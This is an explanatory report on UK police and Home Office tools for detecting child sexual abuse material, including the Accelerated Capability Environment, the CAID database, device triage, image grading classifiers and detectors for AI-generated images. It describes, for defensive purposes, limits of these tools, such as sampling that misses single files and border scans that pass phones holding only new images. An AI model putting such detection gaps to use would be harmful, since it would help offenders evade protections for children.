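# The Home Office's Accelerated Capability Environment and tools for detecting child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated images

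## How ACE works and what the Child Abuse Image Database does

The Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE) is a unit of the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, that brings companies and academics into short technology projects for public bodies. Since the late 2010s, some of those projects have produced or tested software that helps police find, sort and grade child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which includes images, videos and other records of the sexual abuse of children, including AI-generated ones. The early work centred on the Child Abuse Image Database (CAID), the secure national store of such material found by police forces and the National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads the UK's fight against serious and organised crime. CAID went live more than two years before ACE existed.

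### From a problem to a prototype

The Home Office's Office for Security and Counter-Terrorism founded ACE in March 2017. According to the Accelerated Capability Environment's *Annual Review 2018/19*, its first customers worked on communications data (records of who contacted whom, when and how, but not what they said) and on lawful intercept, the authorised interception of messages. Technology in that field was changing too fast for government programmes that took years to deliver. Other customers followed, and by 2018/19 reducing harm from online child sexual abuse was one of five areas in which ACE looked for problems to solve. Its work has since expanded well beyond security to hospital scans and the NHS App. In the financial year 2024-25, 21 government bodies placed orders, according to the Accelerated Capability Environment's *ACE Annual Review 2024-25* (2025).

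The Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE) calls each project a commission and describes the process in an undated brochure for customers. A police force or department brings a problem that it cannot solve by simply buying a product. ACE staff help it describe the problem on a template called the Problem on a Page, and work out the budget, the timescale and whether the job suits ACE. A customer from outside the Home Office also signs a memorandum of understanding, which covers its whole organisation. ACE then advertises the job to the several hundred companies and university groups already signed up as suppliers, and holds a competition. It can do this in days. The approach, price and known risks go into a Commission Order Form for the customer to approve.

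The suppliers then work in sprints, short blocks that each have a defined output, and the aims of each sprint depend on the result of the one before. The customer names a "product owner" who has the authority to make decisions during the project. At ACE, a delivery lead keeps the work on schedule, a technical lead plans it and a technical assurer checks it. ACE's private partner usually sends an invoice at the end of each sprint, and the customer pays the partner directly. When the project ends, ACE hands everything over to the customer.

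The whole process typically takes 12 weeks or less. The Accelerated Capability Environment reported a median of 36 working days "from problem definition to delivery" in 2024-25, down from 45 the year before. It is unclear whether "delivery" means the finished product or the start of the delivery stage, so the figure is better evidence that the process is getting faster than of how long a tool takes to build.

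Because ACE works this quickly, its commissions usually end in a prototype, a demonstration or a report. In one commission, for George Eliot Hospital in Warwickshire, the company Roke took 12 weeks to build software that compares a cancer patient's successive CT scans, using data from 100 patients. In validation it found lesions in seven of nine patients and in 10 of 17 images. A customer can use that result to decide whether the idea deserves more money, but it is nowhere near enough to justify putting the software into routine use. Some commissions involve building very little. When GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, asked ACE how online platforms might verify which of their users are children, the first phase consisted mainly of ten weeks of workshops with technology firms, charities and police, and ended in ten recommendations.

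Suppliers who need sensitive data can work in PodDev, ACE's secure development environment, which runs on Amazon's commercial cloud with an added layer of security. Each team gets a separate space where it can build and test software on real data, and keeps that space only as long as it needs it. This matters most to small firms, which could rarely afford their own infrastructure built to government security standards. The undated brochure says PodDev is accredited up to Secret, the middle of the UK's three classification levels, but the 2025 review says it is accredited only up to Official Sensitive, which is lower. The review is the safer source because it is later and dated. Trials that need real abuse images instead use an isolated system on Metropolitan Police premises in London, which Harrison (2023) describes in *Online child sexual abuse and exploitation (OCSAE) innovation lab*.

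### Who runs ACE

ACE pairs a team of civil servants with a private company that manages the suppliers and delivers the commissions. From the 2017 launch, that company was QinetiQ, a British defence technology firm, which ran the partnership and its supplier community under the name Vivace. QinetiQ won the contract again in 2022 in a joint bid with the innovation consultancy Plexal (Accelerated Capability Environment, 2022). In *Innovation Integrator*, QinetiQ reports more than 800 commissions over its nine years in charge, which ended in March 2026.

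The new lead partner is PA Consulting. The Home Office's *Appointment of new private sector partner* (2026) names PA Consulting and Plexal as joint delivery partners from 1 April 2026. Plexal was also part of the previous arrangement. The contract notice, the Home Office's *Private Sector Partner (PSP) for the Accelerated capability Environment (ACE)* (2026), lists PA Consulting alone as the supplier. The contract was signed on 8 January 2026 for three years, with a possible two-year extension, at a value of £16.5 million before VAT. In the same notice, the Home Office estimated that commissions would be worth roughly £29 million to £49 million a year, compared with £18.3 million in 2018/19, but did not guarantee any of this work. It also kept an option to buy longer-term AI services that could amount to an "AI Lab" for particular customers.

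Little else has changed since April. ACE has moved to new offices in Waterloo and Annette Southgate still heads it, according to its blog post about the launch, *ACE* (2026). In November 2026, ACE's GOV.UK page still described it as a Home Office unit and led with the April appointment. QinetiQ has kept the Vivace name for a separate service, so "Vivace" no longer refers to ACE's suppliers in anything written after March 2026.

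### What CAID holds and who uses it

Before CAID, police forces worked on abuse images separately. If two forces seized copies of the same picture, officers in each had to view it, grade it and try to identify the child. CAID went live in December 2014, and the Home Office extended it to every territorial police force in the UK and to the NCA. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's chief officers, shares responsibility for the data with the Scottish and Northern Irish police.

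According to Harrison, the database holds images and videos, along with case references, severity grades, hashes (file codes, explained below), information about victims, and "series data", which link images that belong together. The material comes from devices that police seize, from police in other countries, and from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them taken down. The NCA also adds images it receives through reports from technology companies, according to the Home Office's *Child abuse image database (CAID)* (2024).

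The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is the only body in the world outside law enforcement with access to CAID. Its *IWF CAID Taskforce* describes how a team of 11 graders and five quality checkers assesses images, adds details such as the child's estimated age and the type of abuse, and returns the results to CAID. Because laws differ between countries, technology companies can use these details to apply the right rule in each. By the end of 2024 the team had produced 2,883,015 hashes, 122,487 of them for videos. Companies that receive these hashes, including those overseas, can block copies of images found in British police raids from their services, which can help protect the children shown.

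Published figures for the size of CAID vary. In 2019, Computer Weekly's *Home Office boosts tools to tackle online child abuse* reported 13 million images, with about half a million more added every two months. *CAID*, a Police Professional article for the database's fifth anniversary, reported only "more than 8.3 million". One count may include duplicates that the other leaves out, but neither publication explains its method. The latest specific figure is over 30 million media files, including videos, from *The fight against child sexual abuse*, a police science magazine article that appears to date from 2024. This is roughly consistent with the 2019 growth rate, since adding three million images a year to 13 million gives 28 million after five years. In May 2026 the Home Office wrote only of "millions of unique files".

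### An investigation with hash matching alone

When a technology company finds an abuse image on a user's account, it reports the image to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house, which passes reports that concern the UK to the National Crime Agency. The agency's referrals bureau receives about 1,700 reports a week, according to its *Child sexual abuse is increasing in severity, complexity and accessibility*. The bureau puts the images into CAID and passes the case to the local police force, whose officers seize the suspect's phone, laptop and drives.

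The force's software then computes a hash for every image on those devices. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and the same file always gives the same code. If the code is already in CAID, the police know what the picture is without opening it and can reuse its existing grade. Some hashes recognise only identical files. Others, called perceptual hashes, are calculated from the picture itself. *Perceptual hashing technology*, a report by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, explains that most perceptual hashing methods first turn the picture grey and shrink it, so that copies that look alike get similar codes.

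Officers have to look at whatever hash matching does not identify. They separate legal images from illegal ones and grade each illegal one, and the courts use these grades in sentencing. Category A, the most severe, covers penetrative sexual activity, sadism and sexual activity with animals. Category B covers other sexual activity, and Category C covers indecent images that fit neither. Three people check an image before it counts as classified in CAID and ready for use as evidence.

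Finally, investigators try to find the children by searching the images for faces, objects, places and school uniforms that might identify a victim or an abuser. CAID has offered face and object matching since at least 2018, when the Home Office mentioned it in *The Child Abuse Image Database*. Once police have identified a child, the NCA shares the images with Interpol and foreign forces so that nobody else starts the same search from scratch.

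A tool that sorts files can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a file that the tool wrongly flags, which could send an officer to examine a family photograph or throw suspicion on an innocent person. A false negative is a file that the tool should have flagged but did not, and it may show a child whom nobody is looking for. Hash matching produces few false positives, because a file's code has to match that of an image people have already checked, but it is prone to false negatives.

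Border Force now scans travellers' devices with a check that takes about 15 seconds and alerts the officer if a phone holds anything from CAID, without showing the officer the picture. *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a Home Office factsheet on the law that lets officers require a suspect to unlock a device, states that the scan detects only known material. A phone that holds only new abuse images therefore passes. The scan has worked as designed, but the result is a false negative if the question is whether the phone holds abuse material. In trials with travellers who consented, 70 per cent of 44 devices (about 31) gave "actionable intelligence", and a third of that (about 10 devices) concerned child protection. These numbers are small and the Home Office did not describe how the group was selected, so they are little guide to how often the scan would find something in wider use.

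Finding new images takes a different tool, called a classifier. This is a model that has learned from many labelled examples to sort images into classes, such as the three severity grades. It can classify a picture that nobody has seen before, but its answer is an estimate, and it can make both kinds of error.

### Where the work piles up

The delays begin with processing a suspect's devices. A one-terabyte drive could take up to 24 hours, according to *The fight against child sexual abuse*, and a suspect may own several drives as well as a phone and a laptop. Until someone has gone through them, police do not know which one matters, or whether it points to a child who is in danger now.

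An officer can grade up to 200 images an hour, according to the same article, so 10,000 images that are not already in CAID would take one person at least 50 hours. These include newly made photographs and videos, which often matter most because the abuse may still be going on. Newly generated AI images add to the workload because they have no hash in the database.

Looking at the images also harms the people who do it. Hash matching spares officers from seeing the same known images repeatedly, but someone still has to look at the unknown ones. In June 2025 the Home Office (2025) signed a contract for psychological screening of the CAID team, with training for staff and managers, at £11,150 before VAT. The contract shows that the ministry takes the risk seriously enough to screen for it, but not how many officers suffer lasting harm or how much a given tool reduces it.

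The best-known claim about the time CAID has saved comes from police feedback that the Home Office published in 2024. Forces reported that a case with 10,000 images used to take up to three days to review and can take an hour after matching against CAID. These figures are users' reports rather than measurements, and the Home Office did not name the forces or give the number of cases. The example also seems favourable. For an officer who grades 200 images an hour to finish in that time, matching would have to deal with the other 9,800, or 98 per cent of the case. The real share could be somewhat lower, since officers can pass over obviously harmless images faster. A collector whose files have circulated for years will produce a case like this, but someone who has been photographing a child at home will not.

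## Tools built for the database: device triage, image grading and scene matching

Police could match files against CAID, but reading everything on a seized drive and grading the pictures that had no match were still slow. In July 2019 Sajid Javid, then Home Secretary, announced new software for both tasks and a third tool that links images taken in the same place. The Home Office's *Pioneering new tools to be rolled out in fight against child abusers* puts the cost of the three tools at £1.76 million and total investment in CAID since 2014 at £18.2 million.

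### The lab and the companies

A company that wants to write such software cannot collect its own test images. In England and Wales, even opening an email attachment can count as "making" an indecent image of a child, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*. The CAID Innovation Lab avoided this problem by testing new technology on a copy of representative live data. ACE helped build the lab in 12 weeks, according to the Home Office's *ACE annual review* (2020). The National Crime Agency and the Metropolitan, Norfolk, Suffolk and Surrey forces then tested all three tools in live conditions. The Home Office called the trials successful, but its announcement did not give the test design, the number of devices or images, or an error rate for any of the tools.

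The review credits ACE with having "facilitated" the tools, which seems the right word. Cyan Forensics, an Edinburgh company that grew out of research at Edinburgh Napier University, had already worked with police when it met the CAID team. The team wanted to try its software but had no practical way to hire such a small firm, because government procurement favoured large suppliers. ACE's existing contracts made it possible. Ian Stevenson, the company's chief executive, thought similar progress could have taken "five years" without ACE. He was interviewed as a satisfied supplier for the *Cyan Forensics case study* (2020) by QinetiQ, which ran ACE's supplier community, so his estimate is a guess from an interested party. The account of ACE's role is easier to believe, since it gives ACE no credit for the technology.

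The Home Office named three companies, Cyan Forensics, Vigil AI and Qumodo, without saying which had built which tool. QinetiQ identifies Cyan Forensics as the maker of the triage tool. The grading tool is the Vigil AI CAID Classifier. Roke, the engineering firm that also built the CT scan software, now develops and sells it. Roke's *Vigil AI* (2025) dates the idea to 2016, a year before ACE existed. Qumodo made a program in which officers could review the classifier's results. Stella Polaris' *Qumodo Discover* (2021), an entry in an online directory of child protection technology, describes the company's search engine of the same name, which finds images containing the same places, people, faces and objects. Qumodo therefore probably made the scene-matching tool.

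### Triage: looking for something, not everything

Police needed a faster first check because they had a backlog of seized devices. In December 2014, the oldest standard computer examination in Greater Manchester Police's queue had been waiting 61 weeks, according to *The Internet Investigation Report* from the public inquiry into child sexual abuse in England and Wales (IICSA).

An ordinary hash check reads each file from beginning to end. Cyan's tool instead checks blocks, the small pieces, usually 4 kilobytes each, in which a drive stores its data. A 500-kilobyte photograph fills about 120 blocks. The developers hash every block of every known image in advance and index the hashes. The tool then reads blocks from all over the suspect's drive and looks each one up in the index. A single match can reveal a known image. This also works for many deleted files, because their blocks usually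 stay on the drive until other data overwrites them.

The tool saves time by reading only a sample of the blocks. If known images fill a fraction *f* of the drive, one randomly chosen block misses them with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* blocks all miss them with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Sampling is a very efficient way to find a collection of images, but a poor way to find a single picture. For example, a one-terabyte drive has about 244 million blocks. If it holds a hundred known photographs of 500 kilobytes each, or 50 megabytes in total, *f* is 0.00005. A sample of 100,000 blocks, 0.04 per cent of the drive, then has about a 99 per cent chance of hitting at least one of the images. If the drive holds only one of those photographs, the same sample has about a 5 per cent chance of finding it, and raising that to 99 per cent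 would take more than nine million blocks.

Penrose, Buchanan and Macfarlane (2015), in *Fast contraband detection in large capacity disk drives*, tested the method at Edinburgh Napier the year before Cyan Forensics began. Police Scotland had asked whether an officer could run the check on the suspect's own computer, which might be old and short of memory. The force's database of six million images would produce about 150 million block hashes, too many for that kind of machine to hold in memory. The researchers used a Bloom filter, which stores a long row of zeros and ones instead of the hashes. Each known block sets eight positions in the row to one. If any of the eight positions for a block on the suspect's drive is zero, that block is certainly not a known one. If all eight are one, it almost certainly is, although other blocks may have set the same positions by chance. The expected rate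 of these false matches was about one in 1.4 million.

Penrose and colleagues then hid 20 megabytes of harmless test images on a one-terabyte drive. A desktop computer sampled 318,900 blocks in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and found eight blocks from the hidden images and two false matches. With only 4 megabytes hidden, the scan needed to sample nearly 1.7 million blocks and took 109 minutes. They traced all the false matches to a recorded television programme. The experiment shows that the principle works, but it used only a handful of machines and no real cases, so it cannot show how often the method would fail in police use.

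The 27 minutes is close to the Home Office's best-known claim for the triage tool, that it cut the time for a one-terabyte drive from "up to 24 hours" to 30 minutes. Those two figures describe different jobs, a slow case of full processing and a quick sample. The claim also implies a 48-fold gain, while Police Professional's *AI to reduce the burden on child abuse Investigators* (2019) reported that the tool was 15 to 20 times faster than traditional methods, which is probably the better guide. Cyan Forensics, since renamed Cyacomb, claims a speed-up of about 16 times for a complete scan and up to 100 times for the first hit.

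In a demonstration published by Forensic Focus as *Cyacomb Examiner and Cyacomb Offender Manager Tools*, Bruce Wilson of Cyacomb says the tool is meant for the request "find me something on this device", not for finding everything. The setting in the demonstration gives a 99 per cent chance of detecting 20 megabytes of known material. A clear result therefore means that the drive probably holds less than 20 megabytes of known material, though it may still hold some. The result does not show whether the drive holds new images.

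This matters most when officers use the tool to decide which devices to leave behind. In a family home they may find a child's school computer and a drawer full of memory sticks, and Wilson suggests scanning these and making "an informed decision" about which to seize. Some of those decisions will be wrong, but Penrose and colleagues reasonably argue that a known chance of error is better than an unknown one, because overloaded forensic units already postpone or drop examinations without looking at the device. They add that any device with a hit should still get a full examination.

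### Grading: the classifier and the officer

The Vigil AI classifier works on pictures and videos that hash matching has not identified. It gives each a score for several classes, including the three severity grades, legal adult pornography and harmless images. Its developers trained it on CAID, using the grades police had already given.

They had to do this largely without seeing the pictures. Developers normally study their training data closely, because odd patterns in it often explain a model's mistakes. According to Roke, the Vigil team instead built software that let trained police users study the images and help record how the model behaved. Roke reports "very high levels of accuracy", but the accuracy entry in its product datasheet, *Vigil AI CAID Classifier* (2025), reads only "Please contact for details".

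Without error rates, a buyer cannot judge what the tool will miss. Suppose a hypothetical drive holds 100,000 unknown pictures, 200 of them illegal, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of the illegal ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 190 illegal pictures and 998 legal ones. At 200 images an hour, an officer could check these in about six hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole drive. But the classifier would miss ten illegal pictures among the almost 99,000 it marked as legal, and one of them might show an unidentified child.

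Roke says that trained officers verify all images by hand. It also says the classifier is most often used to remove harmless pictures and legal pornography, leaving the investigator with the likely abuse images. If officers check only those, they will catch images wrongly flagged as abuse but miss any abuse images the classifier wrongly removed. Roke does not explain how forces deal with this. Checking a random sample of the removed pictures would be a sensible safeguard.

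The Home Office said the classifier would raise grading from 200 images an hour to as many as 2,000. According to the datasheet, today's software handles 10 to 100 images a second on an ordinary PC, or at least 36,000 an hour, so the Home Office's figure makes more sense as the speed of an officer working through images the software has already sorted, at just under two seconds each. Even then, it looks optimistic beside later reports. A tenfold gain would save 90 per cent of the grading time, while Roke's 2025 paper reports officers saving "up to 50-80%" on cases where they use the classifier, and Roke now advertises up to 60 per cent on its product page. Cases involve other work besides grading, so these figures do not refute the Home Office's. Roke also gives no method or number of cases for them.

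There is better reason to think that the classifier helps police reach important images sooner. Roke says that in 2023 it picked out a previously undiscovered image that led directly to a victim being identified. Hash matching could not have found that image, but one case does not show how often the classifier finds such images.

### Whether a court could accept a machine's grade

In 2019 the Home Office was also discussing with senior judges how prosecutors might use machine grading. It does not appear to have published an outcome. The Crown Prosecution Service guidance does not mention machine grading and still relies on people. Three separate police forces must check an image and agree on its CAID grade, and officers must provide a summary description of any images new to the database.

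A classifier that reliably graded images A, B or C would remove only part of this work. For images already in CAID, officers would still choose three examples from each category and describe them in enough detail for a court to pass sentence, including the child's apparent age and any visible pain or sign of drugging. For new images, they would also consider whether the picture reveals that the suspect abused a child in person. Machine grades could still save officers many hours if courts accepted them for the bulk of a large collection and officers described only the examples. Judges would then need to know how often the machine gets a grade wrong, and particularly how often it confuses one category with another, because the category affects the sentence.

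### Linking images by place

Scene matching starts from an image of an unidentified child and searches for other images with the same surroundings. Unlike a perceptual hash, which finds copies of one picture, it looks for different pictures of the same room, using features such as the wallpaper, a bed frame or the position of a window. It usually works by turning each image into a list of numbers that describes what is visible, then finding images with similar lists.

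Scene matching helps investigators combine clues from different photographs. One photograph may show a child's face but nothing that reveals where the child lives, while another, from a different suspect's laptop, shows the same bedroom with a school jumper on a chair. Neither would be enough to identify the child alone, but together they give an investigator both a face and a school to work from.

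Mass-produced furniture and hotel rooms can create false links, and a change of angle or light can hide a true one. Investigators lose time on false links but can reject them by comparing the two images, whereas nothing alerts them to a missed link. The Home Office gave no performance figure for this tool, even an informal one. Stella Polaris reports that Qumodo tested Discover on more than 100 million images and validated it in a victim identification setting. CAID held only 13 million images in 2019, so most of the 100 million probably came from elsewhere. The test is evidence that the software can search a very large collection, but not that the links it finds are correct.

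### The follow-on commissions

ACE's annual review lists three further experimental commissions in 2019-20, all described in the same single line as proofs of concept "to improve the analysis of videos and imagery". Together they covered five techniques, but the review gives no results for any of them.

Video categorisation applies image grading to video. Without it, an analyst may have to watch an entire video to find out whether any part shows abuse. Software can take frames at intervals, score each one and direct the analyst to the worst. Roke's current classifier processes 24 hours of video in two and a half hours, according to its datasheet, although it is unclear whether the ACE commission contributed to this.

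A second commission combined voice signatures, "SPN" and age estimation. A voice signature is a numerical description of how a person speaks, which could link two videos in which the same abuser is heard but never seen. SPN, or sensor pattern noise, is the faint pattern left in a camera's photographs by tiny differences between its light-sensitive cells. An examiner can compare these patterns to estimate whether two pictures came from the same camera. This could link an abuse image to a suspect's phone, or to ordinary photographs taken on the same phone.

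Age estimation predicts a person's age from their appearance, which could help officers separate images of children from legal pornography. It is likely to be least useful for teenagers close to 18, where officers need it most. An estimate could not settle the question in court, because under Crown Prosecution Service guidance the jury decides a child's age and expert evidence on it is inadmissible.

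The last commission was for hashing work for the Innovation Lab. ACE listed it under the UK's intelligence agencies, while the Home Office ordered the other two. Better hashing could mean searching faster or matching pictures even after small changes, but the review does not specify which the agencies wanted.

### The tools in 2026

The roll-out took longer than the 2019 announcement suggested, and accounts of it conflict. QinetiQ wrote in July 2020 that all three tools had reached forces nationwide. Around 2024, *The fight against child sexual abuse* still described the classifier as "set to be phased in" and the triage tool as on trial, but the article cites the 2019 announcement and may have repeated it. The Home Office brochure of May 2024 describes checks against CAID data at the scene of an arrest as current practice. It also quotes an officer whose words appear in Roke's 2023 paper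 as praise for the classifier. Some forces were therefore using both the triage tool and the classifier by then.

Roke says 40 UK forces now use the classifier, which is most of the country's 45 territorial forces. The Metropolitan Police may not be among them. It helped to test the tools in 2019, but in April 2026 it announced in *Met considers AI to quickly identify child sexual abuse victims* that it was "exploring" AI for grading and triage and talking to several companies. It may never have adopted the classifier widely, or it may already have it and want something better. Either way, officers would still make the final decision.

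Cyacomb has taken its triage tool abroad. In 2023 it and the Internet Watch Foundation released an index of 1.7 million known images for police worldwide (Internet Watch Foundation, *New tool allows police around the world to scan*, 2023). In March 2026 the company added Similarity Matching, which can recognise a known picture after a messaging service has compressed it. Block hashing cannot do this because it needs the original data. Accepting near matches also brings a new risk of error, because it requires a threshold for how similar two images must be. Salivio (2026), in *Cyacomb tool spots altered child abuse images faster*, noted that the company had published neither its false positive rate nor how it sets that threshold.

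Online platforms can also use the classifier to find new abuse images, including AI-generated ones. Resolver, a company that sells safety services to platforms, began offering it to them in July 2025, according to TechIntelPro's *Resolver Launches Unknown CSAM Detection Service to Combat Online Child Exploitation*. Recognising abuse in an AI-generated image is a different task from recognising that AI made it. False positives are a much larger problem on a platform than on a suspect's laptop. If a platform received ten million harmless pictures a day, the hypothetical 1 per cent error rate used above would produce 100,000 false alarms daily, each about a customer nobody had reason to suspect. The platform would need a far lower rate, and human reviewers, before it reported anyone to the police.

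The 15-second phone scan applies triage to travellers at the border. The Home Office has not named its maker or explained whether it reads a sample or every file, so the arithmetic for Cyan's tool may not apply. About one in five travellers refused to take part in the trials. Someone carrying abuse images has a reason to refuse, so the trials may have missed the people the scan is meant to find. Under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, a suspect who refuses without reasonable cause to unlock a device commits an offence. Refusal also leads to seizure of the device and a full forensic examination, which could find new images that the scan would have missed.

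## Telling AI-generated images from photographs of real children

When police began building CAID, almost every realistic abuse image was a photograph of a real child, so an investigator who found a new one could assume that the child existed and might still be in danger. Investigators can no longer safely assume this, because image generators can produce realistic images of children who do not exist.

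Newly generated images add to the grading work because hash matching misses them, but they cause a more serious problem when police try to identify the child. Officers may spend weeks looking for a child who does not exist, or they may mistake a photograph of a real child for an AI image and stop looking. In CameraForensics' *Detecting AI CSAM* (2025), the consultant Jon Rouse says that synthetic images can "pollute" CAID and similar databases abroad. If one force uploads a generated image as a picture of an unidentified victim, other forces may start the same pointless search.

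Close inspection does not reliably show whether an image is AI-generated. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that IWF analysts, who view abuse images every working day, often recognise one as synthetic only because they already know the victim whose likeness it uses.

### Abusive, synthetic, or a real child?

Police need to know whether an image shows abuse, whether AI made or altered it, and, most importantly for protecting children, whether a real child appears in it. The Vigil AI classifier addresses only whether an image shows abuse, while a synthetic-image detector estimates whether AI made or altered it. Neither can establish that no real child is involved.

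An AI-generated image can still depict a real child who needs protection, as the case of Hugh Nelson shows. Nelson, who was jailed in October 2024, used software to turn everyday photographs of real children into abuse images. According to Rackham's article from Greater Manchester Police, *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material*, the customers who supplied the photographs were mostly the children's fathers, uncles, neighbours and family friends. A perfect detector would have labelled Nelson's images as computer-made, and an officer who then set them aside would have failed children whose own relatives had ordered the images. Police traced the children mainly through Nelson's chat messages.

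A detector that wrongly labels a genuine recording of abuse as AI-generated can help offenders. The IWF describes a "deepfake defence", in which a suspect claims that a genuine recording came from an AI model. The detector's mistake would give that claim some support.

### How much the IWF finds

IWF (2026) analysts found 6,310 AI-generated still images of abuse in the first half of 2026, 40 per cent more than the 4,512 found in all of 2025, as Pandey reported in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). In 2025 the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos, 14 per cent more than the year before, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). That implies about 7,000 items in 2024. Only 13 of those were videos, compared with 3,443 in 2025, so the number of stills fell by about a third in 2025 while videos rose to over 40 per cent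 of the total. Of the 2025 videos, 65 per cent were Category A.

AI-generated material still appears to be a small part of the child sexual abuse material that analysts find. The IWF confirmed 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated material in 2025, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), and 311,610 reports of all kinds, according to the Home Office, so about one in 635 involved AI. The share of images could be quite different, because a report covers a web page, which may hold one image or hundreds. These counts include only what analysts found, so they are weak evidence of how much exists.

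Children also report sexual images that they believe someone has faked. The Report Remove helpline received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that some of these images may come from ordinary photo editing rather than AI.

### What the law covers

Making, possessing or distributing AI-generated abuse images was already a crime in the UK before 2026. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs, however they were made. Pictures that look like cartoons usually fall under a less serious offence, possession of "prohibited images".

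Nelson's pictures looked like cartoons, but prosecutors relied on a provision that treats an image derived from a photograph as a photograph. Police could link 1,807 of the images Nelson had made to real children, through either a source photograph or the chats. Another 1,391 stayed in the lesser class because they had no traceable source. Rackham calls the result case law, but Nelson pleaded guilty, so the argument was not tested at a contested trial. Police still have a practical reason to trace the source of a synthetic image, because the source can change the charge.

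The Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates an offence of adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "CSA image generator", an AI model optimised to produce child sexual abuse material. The offence applies throughout the UK, and the maximum sentence is five years. The Home Office says the offence targets offenders who adapt models for this purpose, not the developers whose general models they misuse. The Act also extends the existing ban on "paedophile manuals" to cover guidance about AI-generated material.

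A company that tested whether its AI model would produce abuse images risked committing a crime if the model did. The Act therefore lets ministers authorise organisations to carry out such tests. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) gives AI developers and the IWF as examples of organisations they could authorise. The scheme should help companies fix their models before release, but it can do much less about models that people download and run on their own computers. AISI, the government's AI Security Institute, accepts that checks before release "cannot fully prevent misuse".

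### How a detector works, and when it fails

Most synthetic-image detectors are classifiers trained on both photographs and generated images. They mostly pick up statistical traces that people cannot see. For example, a photograph contains noise from the camera's sensor, while a generated image has fine texture characteristic of its generator. The detector gives each image a score and flags those above a threshold the user chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more synthetic images but also flags more real photographs.

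Greater Manchester Police uses software that reads the data a camera or program stores inside a file, but this helps only if police have the original file, not a later copy. Officers also check whether the shadows in a picture make sense.

Detectors do worse on unfamiliar generators because each generator leaves different traces. A detector can learn to recognise the five or ten generators in its training data without learning much about the general features of real photographs. It may then rate images from a new generator as very unlikely to be AI-generated, and the officer sees no sign that the result is wrong. Developers can retrain the detector, but only after collecting enough examples from the new generator.

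*Deepfake detection technology* (2026), a market study commissioned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), supports this caution. It found that accuracy often drops significantly between controlled tests and real use, according to a summary in CEPIC's *Deepfake Detection in the UK* (2026). Biometric Update's *UK deepfake detection report forecasts continued growth for sector* reports that the study attributes this to a shortage of representative training data. The study also found that companies measure accuracy in such different ways that buyers struggle to compare them.

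Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, had professional investigators try six public tools on authentic, tampered and AI-generated images without knowing which was which. The forensic analysis tools caught most of the fakes but wrongly flagged many authentic images, while the AI classifiers seldom flagged authentic images but missed more fakes. Human evaluators did better than all six tools. Detectors built for the police may be better than free public ones, but it would take a published test to show this.

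Such tests are rare in this field. Wolbers, Cubitt and Cahill (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and child sexual abuse*, reviewed 33 studies of AI tools for preventing or investigating child sexual abuse and found only seven that had tried a tool in real or nearly real conditions. Those studies looked at finding abuse and offenders, not at detecting synthetic images, a newer problem that has been studied even less.

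### What a flag is worth

Officers can face up to a million abuse images on a single seized phone, according to the Accelerated Capability Environment's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*. Suppose a detector checks a million images, catches 95 per cent of the synthetic ones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the real photographs. Even at these hypothetical rates, which would please many buyers, how far an officer can trust a flag depends on what share of the images are synthetic.

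| Synthetic share of the million | Synthetic images flagged | Real photographs flagged | Real photographs as a share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95,000 | 18,000 | 16% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 68% |
| 0.16% (one in 635) | about 1,500 | about 20,000 | 93% |

The detector is equally good in every row. As synthetic images become rarer, there are fewer to catch, but the number of real photographs it could misclassify hardly changes.

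If officers set aside everything the detector flagged in the 1 per cent case, they would exclude 19,800 photographs of real abuse along with 9,500 synthetic images. This would save little work, because the flagged images make up less than 3 per cent of the collection. Flags would be far more reliable on the computer of someone who mass-produces synthetic images. If 90 per cent of the million images were synthetic, only about 0.2 per cent of those flagged would be real photographs. Officers would still exclude 2,000 real photographs, some of which might show a child in the suspect's own home.

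A detector's advertised accuracy is therefore not enough for police to judge how likely a flagged image is to be synthetic. They also need a rough idea of how much of the collection is synthetic, which is often what they hoped to learn from the detector.

It would be safer to use the score to decide what officers look at first. They would start with likely photographs of unidentified children and review images flagged as AI-generated later. A team could also weigh the score alongside other evidence before committing weeks to a search. CameraForensics' *AI image detection for investigators* (2026) warns that a wrong label could lead investigators to overlook a real child in danger, and says a person must check the result. The company develops this kind of technology, so it has little reason to exaggerate the risk.

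### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

ACE's main work on the problem began in late 2023, when Andrew Tyeloo, who led data science and AI research at the Home Office, proposed a public competition. ACE's *Innovative solutions unveiled at the Deepfake Detection Challenge Showcase* (2024) describes how DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, joined in. The competition covered deepfakes in general, meaning deceptive images, video or sound made or altered with AI, and their use in child sexual abuse was one concern among several, including fraud and disinformation.

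Two workshops, one for policy staff and one for industry and academics, produced five questions, which the Accelerated Capability Environment's *Launching the Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2024) lists:

- How can a tool find which elements of a file are fake?
- How can content authenticity techniques confirm where a file came from?
- How can data from outside the file help?
- How can tools assist the people who make the judgement?
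- How can "commonsense reasoning" help, for instance by noticing that a scene is implausible?

The question about separate elements is most relevant to abuse images, because a single score for a whole picture is of limited use if the background is synthetic and the child's face is real.

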